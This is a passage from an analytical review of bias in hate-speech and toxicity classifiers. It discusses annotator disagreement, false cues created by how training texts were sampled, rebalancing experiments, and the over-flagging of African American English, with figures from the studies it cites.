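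The simulation may exaggerate the benefit of sharing an identity with the moderators. With about five ratings per comment, the only Black person who rated a comment may also be the moderator who removes it, so the same opinion both decides the removal and measures its benefit to Black readers. This problem affects the majority-of-five version less, because that version uses a model to estimate how people would have judged comments they never saw, and the pattern persists there. Still, the respondents were giving opinions rather than applying a platform's rules, and the comments over-represent borderline cases. The percentages also measure only what readers are spared and leave out the effect on writers whose comments are removed.

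### Training on contested posts

In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), unlike Chen and Lee, trained classifiers to flag comments. They used HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on almost half of the training posts. In the test set they disagreed on 950 posts, and for 405 of these (42.6%) they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive.

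Muhumuza and colleagues read this as a sign that annotators place the boundary between labels differently. That is plausible, but 42.6% is not far above the one-third expected if disputes were spread evenly over the three pairs of labels. The categories themselves may also cause some of the disagreement. Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, warn that annotators can seem to disagree when a scheme forces them to choose between overlapping categories. They studied commercial documents, but the warning applies here because most hate speech is also offensive.

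Carelessness seems a less likely explanation. The workers also highlighted the words that justified their labels, and the highlights of those who disagreed overlapped about as much as the highlights of those who agreed (0.59 against 0.57, where 1 means identical). Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words but chose different labels. If the disagreements came from misreading the post, the highlights should have differed more. Workers could still have clicked the wrong label after highlighting, and Muhumuza and colleagues accept that three annotators per post are too few to separate real differences from noise.

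They then trained three versions of BERT, an older language model. The first learned from majority labels, which is the ordinary method, though they call all three versions "interventions". The second learned from the shares of votes, so a two-to-one split became 0.67 and 0.33. The third learned to predict the answers of 106 individual annotators and averaged the predictions.

| Trained on | Accuracy, unanimous posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Accuracy, disputed posts labelled "offensive" | Average confidence in wrong answers on hateful-or-offensive disputes |
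|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 45.4% | 71% |
| Shares of votes | 80.2% | 57.7% | 46.2% | 65% |
| Individual annotators | 82.6% | 54.5% | 24.5% | 50% |

None of the methods did well on disputed posts, and predicting individuals' labels did worst. But accuracy here appears to mean agreement with the majority label, which is unreliable according to the study. If two workers out of three chose "offensive", another three might well have chosen "hate speech", yet a model that agreed with the dissenter would count as wrong. The drop of 22 to 28 points is therefore partly due to how accuracy was measured. The last column is more informative. It shows that the model trained on majority labels, which had no information about dissent, was the most confident when it was wrong.

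### Can a contested post be mislabelled?

Some researchers conclude that looking for the correct label is a mistake. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Whether a post is hateful depends on where one draws the line between hatred and rudeness.
2. Careful, well-informed people draw it in different places.
3. Nothing beyond people's judgments makes one of these lines the right one.
4. So a contested post has no correct label, and no annotator can mislabel it.

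Fleisig and colleagues argue that there is sometimes no correct label, either because the question was unclear or because reasonable people differ. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2021) recommends keeping every annotator's label, but concedes that this makes classifiers harder to evaluate.

The second premise is true of many posts but not all, since annotators were unanimous on about half the posts in HateXplain. It also doesn't cover people who misread a post, like an annotator who mistakes a comment about chess for one about race. The third premise is an ethical claim, and disagreement alone can't establish it, because people also disagree about questions that have a right answer.

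If nobody can mislabel a contested post, then annotators who find AAE offensive aren't mistaken either, and a classifier that learns from them isn't biased. Most people who hold that nobody can mislabel such a post don't want this result. Fleisig and colleagues want to avoid it, and point out that an annotator can be far from the average without being prejudiced, and that the average itself can be prejudiced. Both points seem right, but they require some standard other than the average.

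Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that the standard for a correct label depends on the dataset's purpose. Descriptive labelling records what annotators think, like a survey. In prescriptive labelling, the dataset builder asks annotators to set their opinions aside and apply a written rule. Both approaches are legitimate, but a dataset builder should pick one.

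One experiment tested how instructions affect agreement between annotators, using 200 tweets from the dataset of Davidson and colleagues on which the original annotators had split two to one. Three groups of 20 people each labelled all the tweets. The first group said whether they personally found each tweet hateful. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.20, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The second group applied detailed guidelines and reached 0.78. The third group got only a one-sentence definition of hate speech and reached 0.15, no better than the group giving their own opinions. So people can agree on most contested tweets if they have detailed guidelines, but a short definition isn't enough.

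"Error" means something different in each paradigm. The Gab post about refugees discussed earlier illustrates this when judged under two moderation policies from *Alignment Inertia* (2026). The permissive one removes only posts that explicitly dehumanise people over a protected characteristic such as race or religion. The restrictive one removes anything that could be considered disrespectful to any group.

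| Task | Label for the post | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Give your own opinion | Two thirds say "hateful" | An answer that isn't the annotator's real opinion |
| Apply the permissive policy | Probably "allow" | "Remove", even if every annotator chooses it |
| Apply the restrictive policy | "Remove" | "Allow", even if every annotator chooses it |

In descriptive labelling, an annotator with racist beliefs who honestly answers "not hateful" has made no error. But the dataset can still misrepresent the population it is meant to describe. If "two thirds" means two people out of three, the share of the population that would call the post hateful could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 99%. In prescriptive labelling, the same annotator's answer may be right or wrong, depending on the policy. The table includes "probably" because someone could argue that forcing people to wear something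 dehumanises them, so even this policy doesn't fully settle the label.

False positive rates make sense in both paradigms if "harmless" is defined, either as allowed by the policy or as harmless in the view of most members of a named group. They are hard to interpret for datasets that follow neither paradigm. Röttger and colleagues put the dataset of Davidson and colleagues in this category because its annotators got a short definition that left much to their own judgment. When two annotators called a tweet hateful and one didn't, nobody can tell whether the third had a different opinion or misapplied the definition.

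### Strict guidelines

Strict guidelines reduce the effect of annotators' private beliefs on the labels. They also give users a written rule to read and object to, which users don't have when the labels rest on the unrecorded opinions of three crowd workers.

Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, take this approach furthest. They wrote policies that contradict each other, from very permissive to very strict, and labelled the same texts under each. A model trained on these examples can't succeed by learning which posts look hateful, because the right answer changes with the policy. They required each policy to be so clear that independent readers would reach at least 0.9 out of 1 on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. In practice they checked this largely by having an AI tool label texts under two wordings of the same policy. The resulting small model scored 91%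 F1 on hate speech, against 87% for GPT-4o, a much larger model that was already old by then. (The lead authors work for Zentropi, the company behind the model.)

The main objection is that Chakrabarti and colleagues achieved this clarity by avoiding criteria that require a reader to infer the author's intentions, and whether a text is hate speech often depends on those intentions. When a rule keeps such criteria, people disagree again. In *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024), legal experts judging whether tweets were liable to prosecution differed over matters such as whether a tweet could incite violence. In *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025), annotators relabelled hate speech data using the United Nations definition, and their agreement was only 0.52 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 1 is perfect.

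Defenders of the idea of a correct label can reply that disagreement about a rule shows where it needs rewriting or where annotators need training. *HateDay* (2024), a collection of tweets in several languages, had its annotators practise on batches of 100 posts until their agreement, measured by alpha, reached 0.7. This is a good answer to the complaint about vagueness, but it doesn't help if the rule is unfair, because trained annotators will apply it consistently. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that writing guidelines can shut out minority views unless the people concerned take part.

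### Annotators from the affected group

People from the group that a post attacks, or whose dialect it uses, may know things that other annotators don't. They also bear more of the consequences when the classifier is wrong. Davani and colleagues describe a study of gang-related tweets in which people from the communities under discussion drew on their own experience and labelled the tweets differently from graduate students. Such people would be rare on a general crowdsourcing platform, and a majority vote would override their labels.

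But annotators' identity can be a poor predictor of their judgments. Sap and colleagues found no significant difference between Black and white annotators on the posts in African American English. Fleisig and colleagues cite a hate speech study in which gender, age, education and sexual orientation did not individually predict disagreement well. Members of the same community also disagree about slurs.

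It makes sense to recruit annotators for what they know, such as a dialect or the experience of being harassed, and to recruit enough of them. In simulations by Ivey and colleagues, five annotators per post were enough to recover a minority's opinion with 92% accuracy when the minority made up 30% of the pool, but even 15 were too few when it made up 10%. The people recruited also have to read abuse aimed at themselves, which can harm them. Muhumuza and colleagues, who favour such recruitment, would require fair pay, informed consent and mental-health support.

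### Predicting each annotator's answer

Davani and colleagues keep each annotator's labels separate during training. Their model has a shared part that reads the text and a small output layer for each annotator, which learns to predict that person's labels. They tested it on the Gab Hate Corpus, a set of 27,665 posts labelled by 18 annotators. A majority vote of the predicted labels scored 59.5% F1 against the real majority labels, compared with 57.3% for a model trained on the majority labels. Training took about two minutes longer. When the predicted labels for a post differed, the real annotators tended to disagree about it too, so a platform could send such posts to a human moderator.

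The HateXplain result counts against this approach, which did worst there on disputed posts. The amount of data per annotator probably explains much of the difference. The average annotator of the Gab corpus had labelled about 4,800 posts, while the HateXplain study gave an output layer to annotators with as few as 50. Davani and colleagues had the same problem when they tried the method on six emotions. It did worse than majority labels on four of them. After they dropped annotators with fewer than about 1,000 labels, it did better on four, though by small margins.

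Grouping annotators is one way to work around the shortage. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters people who tend to agree and trains one output per cluster. This approach outperformed both majority labels and individual predictions. Ivey and colleagues grouped annotators by demographics instead, which improved predictions of politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness.

A moderation system also has to make one decision per post. Davani and colleagues take a majority vote of the predicted answers and Muhumuza and colleagues average them, so a minority opinion that the model has learned can still be overridden when the answers are combined. Both Muhumuza and colleagues and Chen and Lee point to jury learning, a method that lets the operator set how much weight each group's predicted answers get. Muhumuza and colleagues could not test jury learning on HateXplain because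 the dataset doesn't include its annotators' demographics.

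## How the choice of training texts creates false cues

A classifier can learn false cues even if annotators label every post correctly, because what it learns also depends on which posts its developers collect.

Imagine a word that occurs in 10,000 posts on some platform, of which 200 (2%) are harmful. The team needs plenty of abuse to train on, so it looks where abuse is common. It ends up with half of the harmful posts that contain the word but only 1% of the harmless ones, which makes 100 harmful posts and 98 harmless ones. The annotators label all 198 correctly, and the classifier learns that a post with this word is about 50% likely to be harmful. If s₁ is the share of the harmful posts that the team collects and s₀ the share of the harmless ones, then

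odds of harm in the training set = (s₁ / s₀) × odds of harm on the platform

where the odds are the number of harmful posts divided by the number of harmless ones. Here s₁ / s₀ is 50, and it stays at 50 if the team collects ten times as many posts in the same way.

The labels here are all correct, unlike in the case of biased labels. A classifier that takes the whole sentence into account can learn which uses of the word are harmless if it is trained on enough harmless examples. The risk is greatest when the training set has hardly any, because a classifier that treats the word itself as abusive then makes few mistakes in training.

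Teams have a good reason not to collect posts at random, because few posts are abusive. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) cite an estimate in *Detection of Abusive Language* that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. At those rates, annotators would have to read between about 33,000 and a million random tweets to find 1,000 abusive ones. None of the six datasets they compared was a purely random sample. Some teams started with a random sample and added to it, for example with comments by users blocked for personal attacks. Others searched for particular words, or picked Facebook pages on subjects that attract abuse.

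### "I am a gay man"

The best-known study of a false cue is *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), by Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw. They trained a toxicity classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Early versions of the classifier gave the sentence "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score.

The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In a test set from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. Bayes' theorem then gives the chance that a comment is toxic if it contains the word:

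P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

The same calculation works for the other words that Dixon and colleagues counted:

| Word | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Chance that a comment containing it is toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
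| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 12% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |

The figures in the last column are rough, and rounding alone means that the one for "gay" could be anywhere from 48% to 68%. Still, even if every label in the training set were correct, the word "gay" alone would give a classifier good evidence that a comment was toxic. Length probably made the problem worse, since toxic comments tended to be short and "I am a gay man" has only five words.

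To measure the problem, Dixon and colleagues wrote sentence templates and filled them with about 50 identity words. Half of the resulting 77,000 sentences were harmless ("I am a … person, ask me anything") and half were toxic ("… people are gross and universally terrible"). Every word appeared in the same sentences, so a higher false positive rate for "gay" than for "Canadian" must be due to the word itself. The researchers added up the differences between each word's false positive rate and the overall rate, and did the same for false negatives.

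To correct the bias, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 Wikipedia passages containing the affected words to the training data. They assumed that encyclopedia text was harmless, and in a check of 1,000 examples, 99.5% of them were harmless. For each word, they added enough passages to lower the share of toxic comments to the average for comments of that length. By the arithmetic above, "gay" alone would need about 3,200 passages. As a control, they trained another model with 4,620 random passages. They trained every version ten times.

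| | Original | Random passages added | Balancing passages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of differences in false positive rate | 74.1 | 77.7 | 52.9 |
| Sum of differences in false negative rate | 36.7 | 36.9 | 30.7 |
| Chance of ranking a toxic comment above a harmless one (ordinary comments) | 96.0% | 95.7% | 95.9% |

Balancing the training texts helped and barely changed performance on ordinary comments, but it removed less than a third of the unevenness in false positives. Adding more data without balancing it did not help. A sum of 74 is impossible for about 50 words in a single model, so the sums presumably cover all ten training runs. If so, the average difference fell from about 15 percentage points to about 10.

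### Football and a few prolific authors

Identity words are obvious candidates for false cues, and Hartmann and colleagues found in *Lost in Moderation* that commercial moderation services rely on them too. But almost any word can become a false cue if the team building a classifier searches for training texts in the wrong place.

Wiegand and colleagues examined a widely used set of 16,165 tweets that Waseem and Hovy published in 2016. Waseem and Hovy had searched for terms likely to turn up abuse, and many of the tweets they found were about whether women should be football commentators. Wiegand and colleagues ranked the words in the dataset by pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more common a word is in abusive posts than in all posts. The top four were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". In a Twitter dataset that was closer to a random sample, the top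 ten were all swearwords, insults and slurs.

Other datasets also linked harmless words to abuse. In one, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts, and "Hollywood" was among the strongest signs of abuse because of a conspiracy theory about Jews and the media. In a dataset from Facebook, ordinary Arabic names such as Nahid were strongly associated with abuse.

Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the Waseem and Hovy tweets and ran it on 500 new tweets containing "football" or "sport". It flagged 70% of them as abusive, but at most 5% were, so the false positive rate was at least 68%.

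The tweets also came from very few people. One account wrote 1,915, or 99%, of the racist tweets, and two accounts wrote 2,268 of the sexist ones. Wiegand and colleagues put the latter share at more than 70%, but their totals for the dataset imply about 3,800 sexist tweets, which would make it about 60%. Later papers sometimes misreport these figures. *Lost in Moderation*, for example, attributes 70% of the sexist tweets and 90% of the racist ones to a single author.

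When one person writes nearly all the racist tweets in the dataset, a classifier can score well by recognising that person's style and favourite subjects. Some researchers gave their classifiers information about the author and reported better results, but they tested the classifiers only on this dataset. Labels taken from news outlets carry a similar risk, since the classifier may learn to recognise the outlet.

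Wiegand and colleagues then tried removing some of the skew. They measured performance with an F1 score averaged over abusive and harmless posts:

| Test of a classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy tweets | F1 |
|---|---|
| Same dataset, all words | 80.5 |
| Same dataset, without the 17 search terms | 76.3 |
| Same dataset, without 25 topic words such as "football" | 74.7 |
| Five other datasets | 53.0 to 61.7 |

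Some of the drop on other datasets may come from different websites or different definitions of abuse, but a change of website doesn't have to cause such a large drop. A classifier trained on the more random Twitter dataset scored 84.7 on Wikipedia comments, only slightly below its 87.3 on tweets from that dataset. The Waseem and Hovy classifier, also trained on tweets, scored just 60.9 on the same Twitter dataset.

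These experiments don't isolate the effect of the prolific authors, though Wiegand and colleagues recommend limiting the number of posts per author. In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, Arango, Pérez and Poblete similarly question the field's test scores, which looked nearly perfect while large platforms were having little success in detecting hate speech.

### Sampling bias or annotator bias?

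The classifier's error on the film fan's tweet in Davidson and colleagues' dataset was easy to diagnose because the annotators had labelled the tweet correctly. When a classifier over-flags a whole category of text, a team needs an experiment to find the cause. The team can relabel the same texts, or collect new texts and keep the same annotators and guidelines.

| Experiment | If the gap closes | If the gap remains |
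|---|---|---|
| Relabel the same texts | The old labels caused it | The choice of texts caused it, or something outside the training set did |
| Resample and keep the annotators | The choice of texts caused it | The labels caused it, or something outside the training set did |

If each experiment closes part of the gap, both kinds of bias are probably present. If neither does, the cause may be associations that the underlying language model learned before the team trained it as a classifier. Relabelling is informative only if the new annotators don't share the old ones' bias. Both experiments also need a separate test set with labels the team trusts, since a test set with the original skew would hide the problem.

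Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, ran an unusually clean resampling experiment on filters for image-generator prompts. They had a language model rewrite 4,616 prompts in five English dialects, and each rewritten prompt kept the original's label. Annotators therefore had no chance to treat the dialects differently. Kim and colleagues then trained the same classifier on sets of equal size, changing only the mix:

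| Share of standard American English in the training set | Average gap in false positive rate between a dialect and standard English |
|---|---|
| 100% | 11.5 points |
| 99.5% | 5.2 points |
| 99% | 0.1 points |
| One sixth (equal mix) | 0.0 points |

So a skewed mix of texts can create a gap even when the labels are identical. Fixing it took only about 40 prompts, or one percent of this training set, but a classifier for real posts would probably need many more. The harmful prompts here came from a safety benchmark and the harmless ones from photo captions, which makes them easy to tell apart, and the classifier was right almost 100% of the time once its training set included a little dialect. The results at 99.5% and 100% also varied a lot between training runs.

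Resampling can also fail to remove bias. *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (2025) describes a hate speech classifier with a higher false positive rate for African American English. Rebuilding the training set to remove "representation bias" left the gaps about the same, which suggests that they come from the labels or the underlying language model.

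Dixon and colleagues reduced the error by balancing the training texts, but their experiment can't rule out annotator bias as part of the cause. They added passages that they assumed were harmless, without having the original annotators label all of them. If those annotators had wrongly labelled many harmless comments about gay people as toxic, the extra passages would have diluted those mistakes too.

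### Balancing in later systems

Recent tests suggest that balancing still reduces false alarms on harmless texts, but it works unevenly and can make other errors worse. Two tests from 2026 used Civil Comments, a collection of about 2 million comments from a platform that closed in 2017. Jigsaw offers the collection with labels for the identities that comments mention.

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose possible false cues and write each one as a short test that a computer can run. They then selected training comments so that harmful and harmless examples were equally common with and without each cue, and retrained only the last layer of the classifier. They measured accuracy separately for toxic and harmless comments about eight identities and reported the worst of the 16 results. This rose from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa,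 a similar model with more extensive pretraining. BERT's average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Despite the large improvement, both classifiers still misjudged more than a quarter of the comments in their worst group.

Ravuru and Srivastava also ranked words by pointwise mutual information, as Wiegand and colleagues had done. The top ten were all insults, so this check would have missed the identity words. In another experiment, they used a method that trains a second model on the suspected cues and discounts what that model learns. For each of the eight identities, this method was more accurate on harmless comments but less accurate on toxic ones when it used the cues Ravuru and Srivastava had identified instead of the top-ranked words.

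Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, kept the same training comments but gave extra weight to rare combinations of identity and label. The chance that a toxic comment with no identity mention outscored a harmless one mentioning white people rose from 78% to 88%. But at the usual threshold of 0.5, the gap in error rate between comments mentioning white people and those mentioning no identity grew from 20 percentage points to 22. The gap for comments mentioning Black people grew from 17 points to 23, while the gap for those mentioning gay and lesbian people fell from about 17 to 13.

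The reweighted model also gave a toxicity score above 0.99 to between 2.5% and 4.3% of the harmless comments in the three groups Surana examined, whereas the ordinary model gave none of them such a score. These were only a handful of comments per group, but a site that automatically removes high-scoring comments would have deleted them. One was "His skin is white like the Clintons." Surana weighted toxic and harmless comments about each identity as if they were equally common, while Dixon and colleagues aimed for the overall rate of 9.6%, which may explain part of the difference.

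Another way to balance a dataset is to add copies of posts with the identity word swapped. Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, did this in four ways for 2,649 Dutch posts. They tested the classifiers on short templates such as "hug …" and "destroy …", and measured how often the decision changed with the identity word. On harmless templates, this score fell from 0.36 to 0.011 or less with all four methods, but on toxic templates it rose from 0.11 to between 0.20 and 0.32. Bauer and colleagues suspect that unrealistic copies caused the rise. For example, a Dutch idiom for discrediting someone, literally "to make someone black", became the meaningless "to make someone white".

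Some current language models hardly have the original problem. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four of them on 421 templates from HateCheck, each filled in with seven different groups. On the harmless templates, most of the differences between groups in false positive rate disappeared. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, had seemed to over-flag statements about Black people, with a false positive rate of 10.4% against at most 3.6% for other groups. On identical sentences, the excess shrank to 3.6 percentage points. Most of its false alarms about Black people were on reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

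That doesn't prove that balancing fixed these models, since Wang and Song didn't study how their developers trained them. HateCheck has also been public for years, so the models may have seen it in training. And two of the models still missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, Hy4 Preview by 8.3 percentage points and DeepSeek Flash by 4.4. Hy4 Preview flagged "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hate speech but described the same sentence about women as "personal dislike". More harmless examples in training would not correct this error, because the models already flag too few hateful statements about women.

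## Over-flagging of African American English and other dialects

A dialect can become a false cue for toxicity as easily as an identity word can. In African American English (AAE), "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday", and speakers of the dialect don't consider it rude. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues showed that Perspective API gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%. Their study is the best-known evidence that harm classifiers over-flag AAE.

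### Two sets of tweets

Sap and colleagues studied two datasets. The "Davidson tweets" are the 2017 dataset that contains the film fan's tweet. The "Founta tweets" are about 100,000 tweets that Founta and colleagues published in 2018. Crowd workers labelled each of the Founta tweets hateful, abusive, spam or none of these.

To find the AAE tweets, they used a detector that Blodgett and colleagues had built from 60 million tweets with known locations. It combines the tweets' vocabulary with census data on who lives where to estimate how likely a tweet is to be in AAE or in "white-aligned" English. The estimated probability of AAE correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the Davidson tweets and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the Founta tweets. Its correlations with the most serious labels were much weaker, at 0.14 for "hateful" in the Founta tweets and −0.06 for "hate speech" in the Davidson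 tweets.

Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each dataset:

| | Davidson tweets, AAE | Davidson tweets, white-aligned | Founta tweets, AAE | Founta tweets, white-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly called "offensive" or "abusive" | 46.3% | 9.0% | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Wrongly called "none" | 1.1% | 7.9% | 4.2% | 30.5% |
| Accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% | 81.4% | 82.7% |

Each error rate is the share of tweets without a given label that the classifier wrongly gave that label. Both classifiers wrongly labeled AAE tweets "offensive" or "abusive" more than five times as often as white-aligned tweets, and wrongly passed white-aligned tweets as harmless about seven times as often as AAE tweets.

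The first classifier was nevertheless more accurate on AAE than on white-aligned English, because hardly any AAE tweets in that dataset counted as inoffensive. Only 5.7% of its decisions on AAE were wrong, and the wrongly flagged tweets are part of that 5.7%. If they also make up 46.3% of the AAE tweets without an "offensive" label, then

share of AAE tweets without an "offensive" label ≤ 0.057 / 0.463 ≈ 0.12

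At least 88% of the AAE tweets therefore had the label "offensive", so a classifier that flagged every AAE tweet would have matched the labels on those tweets at least 88% of the time.

The 46.3% figure is based on a few hundred tweets at most, since the whole test set had only about 3,700. Some of those few hundred may have been labelled hate speech, in which case the classifier assigned the wrong category of harm rather than flagging something harmless.

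Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on two much larger collections of tweets without toxicity labels. In one, the first classifier gave AAE tweets an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. In the other, which contained 5.4 million tweets by survey participants who had stated their race, the averages were 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for white authors.

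### Five datasets

The pattern extends beyond two datasets. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a simple classifier on each of five datasets. They used the same dialect detector to identify users who write mainly in AAE or mainly in white-aligned English, then sampled from the first group's 1.1 million tweets and the second group's 14.5 million.

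| Training data | Label | AAE tweets given the label | White-aligned tweets given the label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson tweets | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson tweets | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck and colleagues | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta tweets | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
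| Founta tweets | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

The one clear exception was the "racism" label in the Waseem and Hovy data, which the classifier gave to 0.3% of white-aligned tweets and 0.1% of AAE tweets. The racist tweets in that dataset are mostly anti-Muslim, so the classifier had little chance to learn to recognize anti-Black racism.

These are flag rates, not false positive rates. Nobody had labelled the tweets, so the table can't show how many of the flags were wrong.

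### Swearwords or grammar?

Differences in word frequency explain part of the gap. The N-word with a final "-a", which many Black speakers use in a friendly way, appeared in 2.25% of the AAE tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones. "Bitch" appeared in 1.7% and 0.5%, respectively. Davidson and colleagues therefore repeated the test on tweets that all contained the same word.

Among tweets with the N-word, the classifier trained on the Davidson tweets labeled 57.8% of the AAE tweets as hate speech, compared with 64.5% of the white-aligned tweets. It labeled most of the others as offensive. In total it flagged over 99% of the tweets in each dialect, so dialect made almost no difference to whether a tweet was flagged. But the classifier trained on the Founta tweets labeled 7.4% of the AAE tweets with "bitch" as hate speech, compared with only 2.7% of the white-aligned ones.

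These two words can't explain the whole gap. The classifier trained on the Davidson tweets flagged about 22% of all AAE tweets and 8% of white-aligned tweets, a difference of nearly 14 percentage points. Even if it flagged every tweet containing either word, the difference in how often the words appear between the two groups would account for only about three of those points.

Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, trained BERT classifiers on the Davidson and Founta tweets and ran them on 50,000 tweets in AAE. They then replaced the swearwords in about 6,000 of these tweets with milder words, changing "Brittany dry ass" to "Brittany dry butt", for example.

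| Label | With swearwords | After replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive (Davidson tweets) | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Abusive (Founta tweets) | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Hateful (Founta tweets) | 27.9% | 5.5% |

So swearwords matter a lot, but most of the reworded tweets were still flagged. One classifier still labelled Brittany's "offensive", and the other still labelled it "abusive". Imperfect rewording explains some of this. In a check of 50 tweets, only 78% had lost all their swearwords and kept their meaning. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, repeated the experiment and confirmed that removing swearwords reduces flagging, but found that the size of the effect depends heavily on the replacement words.

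To test the effect of grammar, Harris and colleagues listed constructions typical of AAE, such as the habitual "be" in "he be working out". In the three categories of construction with enough tweets to judge, the first classifier labeled between 27.9% and 28.7% of the tweets offensive, close to the 28.5% it labeled offensive among all 50,000 tweets.

The comparison is weak evidence that vocabulary matters more than grammar. The detector had already classed all 50,000 tweets as AAE, so Harris and colleagues were only comparing AAE tweets with each other. If the classifiers react to many features of AAE grammar, the tweets without a listed construction would get higher scores too. The list also included some swearwords. A better test, which Harris and colleagues suggest for future work, would put the same sentence into both grammars.

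### Dialect, race and the detector

Many people conclude from this research that annotators who don't understand AAE make classifiers unfair to Black writers. To get there from the figures above, one has to assume four things:

1. The detector finds AAE reliably, and AAE is a fair proxy for Black writers.
2. The average AAE tweet is no more toxic than the average white-aligned tweet.
3. The annotators caused the gap, and not the way the tweets were collected.
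4. The annotators' labels are good enough to measure the classifier's errors.

The detector is crude because it only looks at vocabulary. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) used its estimates to select 10,000 tweets in each dialect. One of the "AAE" tweets consists entirely of "Smh" ("shaking my head"), which the detector rated 90% likely to be AAE.

The dialect estimates correlate at only 0.21 with authors' self-reported race. This doesn't discredit them, since many African Americans don't write in AAE or do so only sometimes, but it means that a gap between dialects shouldn't be reported as a gap between races. When Sap and colleagues compared authors by self-reported race, the classifier's average probability of "offensive" was about 1.5 times as high for African American authors. In the comparison by dialect, it was about twice as high for AAE.

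A more serious worry is circularity. If a swearword is common in tweets from Black neighbourhoods, the dialect detector may treat it as a sign of AAE. Annotators who label all swearing "offensive", whoever does it, would then produce a correlation between AAE and offensiveness. Sap and colleagues checked for this by leaving out all tweets with a given word, one word at a time. Almost all the correlations remained. The exception was the correlation between AAE and the "hateful" label in the Founta tweets, which fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without tweets containing the N-word. The check suggests that no single word explains most of the correlations, but it doesn't test what would happen if all the swearwords were excluded at once.

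### Are the tweets equally toxic?

Sap and colleagues say they assume that AAE and white-aligned tweets are equally toxic, and that testing this would take a deep understanding of social norms about swearing. Davidson and colleagues concede that they can't rule out real differences between their two sets of tweets. Researchers still make this assumption. Ghimire found that the popular open model toxic-bert gave AAE tweets an average toxicity score of 0.28 and white-aligned tweets 0.15. Ghimire calculated false positive rates by treating all 20,000 tweets as harmless, though some surely weren't, as the paper acknowledges.

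Whether the assumption is true depends on what "toxic" means. If it means rude by the standards of the average American reader, a group that swears more will write more toxic tweets, and part of the gap is real. If it means hostile to the people being addressed, a count of swearwords is a poor measure of it.

Real differences in swearing could explain why classifiers label AAE tweets "offensive" more often, but they don't explain the hate speech labels well. Davidson and colleagues expected more hate speech in white-aligned tweets, because African Americans are so often its targets, yet two of their classifiers applied the hate speech label to AAE tweets about twice as often.

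### Annotators or keyword searches?

A classifier trained on the Davidson tweets could have been biased even if the annotators had been perfectly careful, because the keyword search collected a skewed sample of AAE. Some of the Hatebase terms are everyday words among AAE speakers and are much more common on Twitter than the other terms, so the search collected a disproportionate number of AAE tweets, nearly all containing a listed term. If 88% of the AAE tweets in a training set are offensive, AAE predicts offensiveness well in that set, whether or not it does elsewhere.

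The Founta tweets are less open to this objection. The team began with a random sample and then added negative tweets that contained Hatebase terms. The correlation with AAE was still 0.35.

The Waseem dataset offers a rough test of the annotators' role, because feminist and anti-racism activists labelled it instead of crowd workers. A classifier trained on it still labelled AAE tweets as sexist twice as often as white-aligned ones. Davidson and colleagues infer from this that activists may share other annotators' biases. But the tweets came from the same keyword search as Waseem and Hovy's, so the sampling could equally well explain the result.

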